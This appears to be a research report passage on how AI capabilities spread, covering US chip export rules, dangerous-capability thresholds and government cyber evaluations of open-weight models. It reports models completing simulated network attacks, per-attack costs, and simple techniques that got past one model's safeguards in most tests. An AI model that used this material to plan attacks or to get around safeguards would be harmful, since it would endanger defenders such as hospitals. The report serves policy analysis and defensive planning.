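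### Converting the cap into chips

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This makes chips comparable when their makers quote speeds for operations of different bit lengths. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832.

| Provision | TPP | H100 equivalents |
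|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Company with national status, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Company with national status, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* rounds the country cap to 50,000 high-end chips and the doubled cap to 100,000. The rule's drafters also seem to have calculated in H100s, since the two allocations for national status are exactly 40,000 and 320,000 times 15,825, roughly the total processing performance of one H100.

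The cap could have supported a serious AI project. One developer with all 49,900 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in about two months. A buyer with 1,700 chips would need almost five years to do the same.

BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards a country's cap, and small orders needed no licence. Thirty unrelated companies that each bought the maximum available without a licence would have brought in more chips in one year than the cap allowed in three.

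TPP leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well a chip runs large models. The newer H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. When BIS (2026) later decided which chips it would consider for China, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

### A threshold that moved with open models

The rule would also have imposed the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). It exempted published weights and let developers continue publishing them.

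That threshold could rise. The control did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If *C* is the compute that went into a closed model, and *C*<sub>open</sub>(*t*) is the compute needed to match the best open-weight model at date *t*, the control applied when

*C* > max(10<sup>26</sup>, *C*<sub>open</sub>(*t*))

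If a developer published a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would no longer be controlled, even though it had not changed. This is sensible, because withholding a model from a foreign government achieves little if that government can download one just as good.

This provision put a measure of diffusion into the law. Exporters would have had to know how good the best open-weight model was to tell whether they needed a licence. The provision also gave foreign companies some influence over American export controls, because a Chinese developer could have loosened them by publishing a strong enough model.

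Officials would have struggled to calculate *C*<sub>open</sub>. The rule named no benchmarks, and referred to an "aggregate" of them in one place and an "average" in another. It also didn't specify whose training methods to assume, although the "number needed" could differ severalfold between developers, as the examples of Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. BIS offered to classify individual models on request, which would have settled those cases but left other developers uncertain.

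*The Open Weight Paradox* objects that the rule restricted access to chips while open model weights were free online. It also accepts that US free speech protections would make a ban on publishing weights hard to defend in court. The objection is strongest when open models match closed ones. While open models trail by several months, a control on closed weights still protects the closed models' lead, which is all the moving threshold was meant to do.

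### What the tiers measured

As an operational variable, the rule combined a category (the tier) with a quantity (the cap) and used access to hardware as a proxy for AI capability. An exporter could quickly look up a country's tier and add up the TPP of an order, so the variable was far easier to observe than a score from 1 to 5 for "distribution".

The tiers measured what countries were permitted to import, which can be a poor guide to what they have. New Zealand could have bought unlimited chips but might have bought none, while a middle-tier country with several approved operators might have gained many data centres. The caps also ignored population. With 50,000 chips each, India would have had one for about every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11.

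The rule also did not restrict most *use* of AI. Approved operators could sell access to models through an API and rent out chips for running models, unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have some of the highest shares of AI users in Microsoft's estimates, were in the middle group. Using the tiers to measure how widely people could use AI would have ranked them below Italy, which was in the top group.

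WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes previous BIS advice that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not import chips might therefore rent them through the cloud in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule closed part of this gap by barring approved operators from training models above the weights threshold for companies based outside the favoured group. Smaller training runs remained possible, so a map of chip locations would still have missed some of the companies that could train on them.

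The 1,700 chips that a buyer could import without a licence could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about 68 days. The exemption was therefore large enough to train one of the best open-weight models of the month in which the rule came out, though it was small compared with a cluster of 50,000 chips. More efficient training methods would have let the same number of chips train more capable models each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025 would take 10<sup>24</sup> in 2027, and 1,700 chips could train it in about 17 days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a more cautious assumption, they would need a little over six months.

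A defender of the caps could reply that they were about relative capability, and that the performance effect would have kept the owners of the largest clusters ahead. This defense is fair if the concern is competition with the United States, but weaker for a fixed danger such as help with a biological weapon, because an attacker doesn't need the newest model if an older one is good enough.

Import figures count a chip bought in Malaysia and smuggled into China towards Malaysia, so they overstate Malaysia's computing power and understate China's. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies wanted to add Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, to a list of entities suspected of smuggling American technology to China. That is a suspicion, and it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. Estimates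 based on import figures should therefore include a range for smuggled chips instead of assuming there are none.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group. The middle group included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, Portugal and Greece. Israel was also in the middle group. A scenario writer who assumed that all American allies were in the favoured group would have misplaced these countries. The tiers reflected a judgement, not explained in the operative text, about risk and importance to the AI supply chain, so nobody could have predicted a country's tier from its treaties.

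### The arguments for and against

BIS defended the worldwide licence requirement as the most effective way to address the risks of exporting large numbers of chips and the most advanced model weights. American intelligence officials had warned that AI could help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. If only some countries need licences, a buyer can order through a country that doesn't. A cap also limits the damage when a government fails to notice that chips are leaving its country.

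The rule's larger aim was to keep AI development abroad on American hardware and under American security standards. In a RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asks whether export controls can create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The case that they can depends on bargaining power. Countries that want to train or run advanced models have few good alternatives to American chips, so the United States can ask for secure data centres and distance from China's military in return. Under the rule, a government that cooperated could get a higher cap, and its companies could apply for national status.

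Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It argued that the United States wins by selling its technology to the world. Nvidia had a great deal of revenue at stake, but the case for the rule does rest on a weak premise, that capped countries would have no good alternative to American chips. If Chinese companies could soon sell good enough chips in large numbers, the caps would push customers towards them. Otherwise, a capped country would have to accept American terms or have less computing power. It was uncertain in 2025 how fast Chinese chip production would grow.

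Governments in the middle group complained instead that the rule would put their companies at a disadvantage. Poland shares a single market with Germany, but a German company could have built a cluster of any size while a Polish competitor waited for a licence. Even a country far below its cap would have had reason to worry, because investors would have wondered whether a second or third data centre would get its chips.

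The Trump administration took up both objections, claiming that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. The diplomatic complaint seems well founded, but the one about innovation is harder to judge because the caps never took effect and companies that sold or ran chips abroad would have done much of the compliance work.

### What happened to the rule

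The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule. BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It also issued guidance on diverted chips, Chinese-made advanced chips and the use of American chips to train AI models, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes.

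The country caps, the worldwide licence requirement and the control on weights therefore never affected a shipment, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes advanced chips as still subject to a worldwide licence requirement that the government had stopped enforcing. In August 2026, the online federal code still contained the exemption for allies (eCFR, *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). A researcher who coded the policy from the regulations alone would have recorded three tiers for a period in which two of them made no difference.

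One older restriction remained in force. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever the chips were going. The AI Diffusion Rule merged this requirement into its own worldwide licence requirement, and BIS later had to confirm that it was still enforcing the earlier requirement, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains.

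In January 2026, BIS loosened one of its controls on China and Macau. It began to review export applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

### The controls of November 2026

The replacement came on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including the tiers, the small-order exemption, the approved status for data centres and the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

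The new rule focuses on who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in a restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones. It also covers capacity that reaches the company through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

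This deals with the cloud problem more directly than a country cap could, although 750 chips are still enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about five months. It is also harder to monitor, because customs records can show how many chips enter Malaysia, but only the data centre's own records show who rents them. The rule therefore leaves much of the monitoring to exporters. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

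The new rule still sorts countries into groups. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five are exempt if they report every month. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, under which approved organisations can receive chips without a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) compares the new controls to the old rule in its title, but unlike that rule, they have no national caps or favoured list of 18 allies.

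The table shows how the rules have changed for a locally owned company with no special status and no Chinese customers that wants 60,000 H100s.

| Country | AI Diffusion Rule, as written | In practice after May 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No cap | No licence | No licence |
| Poland | Over the cap, so refusal | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | Over the cap, so refusal | No licence | Licence |
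| China | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed, then case-by-case review from January 2026 | Licence, with new limits on renting chips abroad |

Poland and Malaysia were in the same tier in 2025 and are now in different groups. A variable called "tier 2 country" would have no meaning in the current system.

The new controls could also change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one, and a court might agree that it did.

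### Policies as events

A scenario set written in March 2025 could reasonably have used the three tiers as background for 2030, but every scenario in it would have been out of date by mid-May. A set written that summer could have made the opposite mistake of assuming that Malaysia would keep importing chips without a licence.

Export rules like these are better treated as events that may happen in a scenario. The writer can have the United States reintroduce national caps in 2028 in one branch but not in another, then see how much the two futures differ. Each event needs a list of the countries and companies it affects and a date on which enforcement begins. The date is needed because a rule can be law without being enforced, as the AI Diffusion Rule was for 22 months, during which its caps never applied.

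Some rules are stable enough to treat as fixed background. The licence requirement for companies headquartered in China has been in place since 2023, under two administrations that disagreed about most of the other rules. Its terms have changed, however, so the scenario writer should assume that some restriction on China exists and vary how strict it is.

The number of chips in a country changes more slowly than the rules. Poland gained no computing power on the day its cap disappeared, and a new cap would not have removed the chips it already had. A scenario can therefore track the number of installed chips from year to year, with each policy event changing how fast it grows. Under the November 2026 rule, an event can also change who may use installed chips, so the writer should also record the main users of each country's chips.

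## Tiers defined by dangerous capabilities

BIS wrote its export rules partly because American officials feared that AI would help people build weapons or attack networks, but it counted chips, which are a poor measure of whether anyone can do either. An alternative is to measure the spread of the dangerous abilities. Each capability tier is then a threshold, such as "can take over a small company's network unaided", and the diffusion variable is the date by which a stated group of actors has a model that meets it.

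### Why measure danger separately

The argument for defining tiers by dangerous capabilities has three premises: severe harm depends more on particular abilities than on general competence, those abilities spread at a different pace from general benchmark scores, and governments and companies have to respond when an ability reaches an absolute level, however far ahead the frontier is by then. If all three hold, planners who rely on a general measure, such as the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, will get their warning at the wrong time.

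Network attacks partly support the claim about particular abilities. An attacker has to find a weakness, write an exploit (code that uses the weakness to take control) and move from machine to machine. A model that can't do these things is of little help, even if it does well on a law exam. But a long attack also takes planning and persistence, which are useful in almost any job, so a dangerous ability can improve a good deal without anyone training for it. When a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 technically capable and substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models.

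The evidence on pace is less consistent. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Epoch AI's figures show the reverse, with a general lag of four months in early 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months in Barry's analysis. The two sets of figures cover different models and periods, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that general and cyber lags can differ by two or three months and that either can be longer. A two-month difference matters a lot to a ministry deciding what to fix before winter, but hardly at all to a scenario for 2035.

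If a target's weakness stays fixed, a model that can exploit it remains dangerous even after more capable models appear, so it makes sense to define the tier by an absolute level of capability. But the level at which a model becomes dangerous depends on the target's defences. If most hospitals harden their networks, a model that could have broken into them in 2026 may be nearly harmless to them in 2028. The definition of a threshold should therefore describe the target as well as the attacker's model.

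### How companies define the levels

Developers of frontier models already use such tiers to decide when they need stronger precautions. OpenAI defines levels in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic defines two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons.

| Level | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important weaknesses | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training in making a known threat |
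| OpenAI Critical | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Not covered | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to produce known weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Not covered | Significantly helps skilled, funded teams to produce new weapons, with damage far beyond past catastrophes |

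OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. High and CB-1 are different thresholds, though they look similar in biology. One company could judge that a model gives "meaningful" help while the other judges that the help is not "significant".

These definitions describe events in the world, and no test score corresponds to them exactly. Evaluators usually start with cheap automated tests on a version of the model that rarely or never refuses requests. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is below the level, but passing is only weak evidence that it has reached the level, so evaluators then need a harder test. They may ask outside experts to probe the model, or run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Finally, the company's safety staff and executives make a judgement based on the results.

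Tests can also become too easy within months. According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete its expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

Developers sometimes assign a level as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't concluded that it did. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking puzzles between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that the company then began planning as if every future model could support powerful attacks. This is prudent, but it makes the date a level is assigned a poor estimate of when the capability arrives, which may be later or never.

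Companies also respond differently to similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although OpenAI did not launch it in the same restricted way. A scenario writer who counts the models labelled "High" would be counting company decisions and would miss any developer that doesn't use the scale, so tests by outsiders are a better basis for a count.

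### AISI's study of open-weight models on cyber tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most useful measurement of this kind. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding weaknesses in websites. Eighteen were suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

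The second was a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, from initial access to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" |
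|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older and not a frontier model on cyber |

AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months comes from the GLM-5.2 row. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

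AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A planner can't use a four-month lag in hacking to estimate how soon open-weight models will catch up in biology, where the relevant skills, training data and tests are different. AISI adds that the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

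Other estimates of the cyber lag between open and closed models are similar. Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's results also depended heavily on the testing budget. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it completed half of those that take 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag itself. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore record a threshold as uncrossed long after a patient attacker could cross it.

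### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations extend the comparison back to 2025 and forward to the autumn of 2026. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from a Chinese developer at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

The following July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how uneven one model can be within a single domain. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But on a public test of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious result, which was running arbitrary code on the target. The best models did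 so on 20 of the 41.

The next large step was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The company held back its weights for two weeks in August because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated a lag of about four months. Barry's lag of six to seven months is also for GLM-5.3. If both lags are measured back from the model's release in late August, CAISI's estimate puts it at about the level of Mythos Preview, while Barry's puts it at the level of models that came before Mythos Preview.

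Anthropic's tests favour CAISI's reading. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the control of their developers. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so CAISI's independent estimate is valuable support. Irregular's results are less dramatic. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, and GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical.

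### A worst-case test in biology

A developer that plans to publish weights has to assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made a deliberately dangerous version to test. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and gave it access to the web.

Refusals greatly lowered the ordinary release version's scores, to zero on one set of long biology questions. The altered copy was strong on long written answers and on the practical know-how that textbooks tend to omit, but it fell far short of human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. It also did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

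OpenAI decided to publish, reasoning that another open-weight model already performed about as well, so the release would add at most a small amount of biological risk. This relative argument qualifies the premise that only absolute levels matter. It is reasonable for one release, but over a series it can hide that a threshold has been crossed, which an absolute tier would record. Ten developers could each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last and rightly claim to have added little, while together moving publicly available capability past a threshold that nobody would have crossed in one step.

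The test is limited because OpenAI judged its own product with 2025 methods, and outsiders can keep applying newer methods to weights they already have. Written tests are also an uncertain guide to laboratory work. Even so, testing a copy of the model with its refusals removed is the right approach for a diffusion measure.

### From a frontier date to a wide-availability date

For a dangerous capability *c*, a planner can estimate the date of wide availability with a simple sum:

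*T*<sub>wide</sub>(*c*) = *T*<sub>frontier</sub>(*c*) + *L*<sub>*c*</sub>

*T*<sub>frontier</sub> is the date when a frontier system first crosses the threshold, and *L*<sub>*c*</sub> is the lag for that capability. "Wide" here means the weights are free to download. Strictly, the formula requires the future catch-up time, but a measured lag such as AISI's describes only the past.

"The Last Ones" provides a test of the formula. Mythos Preview first completed all 32 steps in April 2026, in three of ten attempts. Adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April, the date of the model's restricted release, gives a range of 7 August to 7 November 2026.

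Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to complete the range, arrived slightly early. It succeeded in one of ten attempts when AISI and CAISI tested it in July. Moonshot had planned to release the weights by 27 July, 111 days after Mythos Preview's release.

Whether the formula did well depends on what counts as crossing the threshold. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder, and Kimi K3 was clearly not at that level. Kimi K3's one success in ten is much closer to the original Mythos Preview's three in ten, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. GLM-5.3 arrived inside the predicted window and was stronger than Kimi K3 on cyber tasks, so it is more likely to have reached the higher level by December.

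A success rate of one in ten may be enough for some attackers. If attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 would cost $46, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network most of those attempts would risk discovery. But a criminal with hundreds of possible victims might accept a 10% success rate against each.

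The next threshold is solving Zero Energy, a harder AISI range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI announced these results on 1 December, but OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The formula should start from the September date, because starting from the announcement would delay the warning by three months. That puts an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027.

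That estimate is less certain than the one for "The Last Ones". A configuration error in Zero Energy's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the threshold may be easier to reach than it looks. Zero Energy may also require a jump in capability that open-weight developers take longer to match. A scenario writer could reasonably keep January as the early case and use the end of 2027 as the late case.

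### The adaptation buffer

In a 2025 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She proposes using this time to make society more resilient, as an alternative to nonproliferation, which tries to stop the capability from spreading at all. As the capability becomes cheaper to build, stopping its spread means controlling more and more people and machines. AISI similarly describes the cyber lag as time for defenders to prepare.

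A buffer is long enough if

*L*<sub>*c*</sub> − *n* ≥ *A*

where *n* is the time before defenders learn of the capability and *A* is the time they need to adapt. Developers and governments can lengthen *L*<sub>*c*</sub> by delaying the release of weights or protecting training methods. A frontier developer can reduce *n* by disclosing what its model can do and giving defenders early access. Defenders can reduce *A* by preparing before they know the details.

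For the first partners in Anthropic's restricted release, *n* was close to zero, and they had almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. The roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had only about twelve weeks. A flaw the partners have found stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and every user installs it. A hospital outside the programme has to wait for its suppliers to write fixes, so its effective buffer may be a few weeks.

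Advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) shows what *A* includes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the agency's recommendations, such as fixing weaknesses within hours, removing unnecessary systems from the internet, taking offline old equipment that nobody can patch or monitor, and testing backups. The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. Many organisations have had years to take these steps, which suggests that a few extra months of buffer would achieve little without money, staff or a legal duty to act.

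The same lag can be long enough in one domain and too short in another. A software company can send a fix overnight. Defences against a biological weapon might include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines, some of which take years. If *L*<sub>*c*</sub> were seven months and *A* were three years, the buffer would be too short even if defenders knew everything on the first day. Toner's approach is weakest in such cases, which strengthen the argument for trying to restrict access as well, at least until the defences are ready.

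### Problems with a danger-only measure

Outsiders can't easily repeat many of the tests. AISI keeps much of its cyber suite private, and it needed help from the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC to build Zero Energy. Running the test was much cheaper than building it, at a median of $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra. Keeping tests private makes it harder to tune models to them, but scenario writers must then rely on a few institutions to keep publishing results. A public benchmark, such as the Chrome test that AISI and CAISI used, is a useful backup.

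Safeguards create a gap between what a model can do and what its users can get from it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. A scenario should therefore record both the date each capability first appears anywhere and the date it first becomes available without effective safeguards.

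The help a model gives also depends on who uses it. AISI's ranges measure what a model does alone, and AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy could help a human attacker. A model that stalls at step 17 fails as an autonomous attacker, but it may still save hours of work for an expert who can get it past that step. A beginner may get nothing from the model until it can complete the whole chain. The date of "wide availability" is thus earlier for skilled attackers than for unskilled ones. The company levels for biology sensibly specify the user, from a person with basic training to an expert team.

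A variable that covers only danger would also leave out most of the reasons people want open-weight models, such as privacy, control and low cost. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Hacking ability is also useful to defenders. The firm Vals tested models on simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model. The head of Vals sees the low price as a strong incentive for defenders to use open models. A small hospital that can't get into a trusted-access programme could use such a model to test its own network. The model's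 release may therefore give the hospital its first affordable way to adapt, even though it also ends the hospital's adaptation buffer.

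## How other published scenario sets encode diffusion

Scenario sets rarely say when criminals will be able to download a capable hacking model, though a hospital would find that date useful. They more often describe how many companies or countries build frontier systems, so readers must work out who else can run or use them. In some sets, diffusion is an axis that distinguishes the futures. In others, it results from events in the story, and one major set leaves it out of its scenarios.

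### Companies and countries in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*

The Centre for Future Generations' set has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings. The Centre's *The future of AI* introduces them with two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether advanced AI development is "concentrated under a single dominant actor" or "spread across multiple competing actors". The second variable encodes diffusion, but only among the actors developing advanced AI.

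The nine yes-or-no parameters behind the scenarios are more precise. There is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The US margin over China is "narrow" if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Together, these parameters distinguish a company's lead from a country's lead, which a single axis from "centralised" to "decentralised" can't do.

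| Clear front-runner | Narrow US margin | A world that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One American developer is at least a year ahead of everyone |
| No | No | American developers are close together, and China is at least a year behind the best of them |
| No | Yes | American and Chinese developers are all within a year of each other |
| Yes | Yes | A Chinese developer or an international consortium is at least a year ahead |

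The Centre for Future Generations ruled out the last combination unless countries have signed an AI safety agreement, because companies rather than consortia lead AI development today. But a Chinese company could gain a one-year lead without any agreement, and an American developer that has fallen behind still counts as "less than 1 year ahead". The rule therefore also excludes a Chinese lead of this kind, which many American officials worry about.

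When it explains this rule, the Centre describes the narrow margin as a US lead of *at least* a year, the opposite of its own definition. That must be a slip, because an American company with a long lead would then satisfy both parameters and the rule would have nothing to exclude. Readers can find this error by checking the parameter's definition, but they have no similar definition for checking the Government Office for Science's conflicting scores for Slow Burn.

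The parameter for powerful open-weight models uses a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which becomes outdated quickly even in the Centre's own stories. In Plateau, the largest public models are well past that threshold by mid-2026, so an open-weight model could count as "powerful" in 2029 while being far behind the frontier. The related parameter for guardrails covers closed models and biological design tools, so, read literally, it could be "yes" even if people do enormous damage with open-weight models.

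Plateau's two endings add detail that the parameters lack. In Decentralised Mayhem, an open-weight developer matches the leader's new AI agent after four months. It publishes the weights, which it has designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, but withholds the software that makes the model a reliable agent. By December 2027, a research collective has broken this protection against fine-tuning without making the model worse, and uncensored copies are circulating. The scenario therefore gives separate dates for publication and uncontrolled availability, which a planner concerned with misuse would want. The United States, the EU and China respond by banning the publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This limit is a tenth of the Centre's own threshold for a powerful open-weight model.

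In A Bright Winter, investment collapses and only the biggest AI companies are well placed to survive. But open-source models keep prices low, and by 2029 AI feels "truly democratised". There are fewer strong AI developers but wider access, so a reader could reasonably place the scenario at either end of the development axis.

Big AI is also hard to classify. A few dominant companies control advanced AI, which is more than a "single dominant actor" but hardly a spread of competitors. The United States moves towards restricting open models after a series of deepfake crises, and investors demand closed systems. The public still uses AI constantly as the interface for daily life.

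Diffusion can differ within one scenario. After the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open-weight models, the Centre gave Takeoff an updated ending with more developers in more countries. Someone who used only the five scenario names in a workshop would miss this difference.

### Months, shares and secrecy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a single detailed story in which the spread of capability is an outcome of the plot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it, aiming for "predictive accuracy". The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors start 3 to 9 months behind, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company.

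| Date in the story | Best system inside OpenBrain | What outsiders can use | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1, and an open-weight model at least as good as the older Agent-0 | DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has 12% of the world's AI compute |
| January to February 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it | Spies steal Agent-2's weights |
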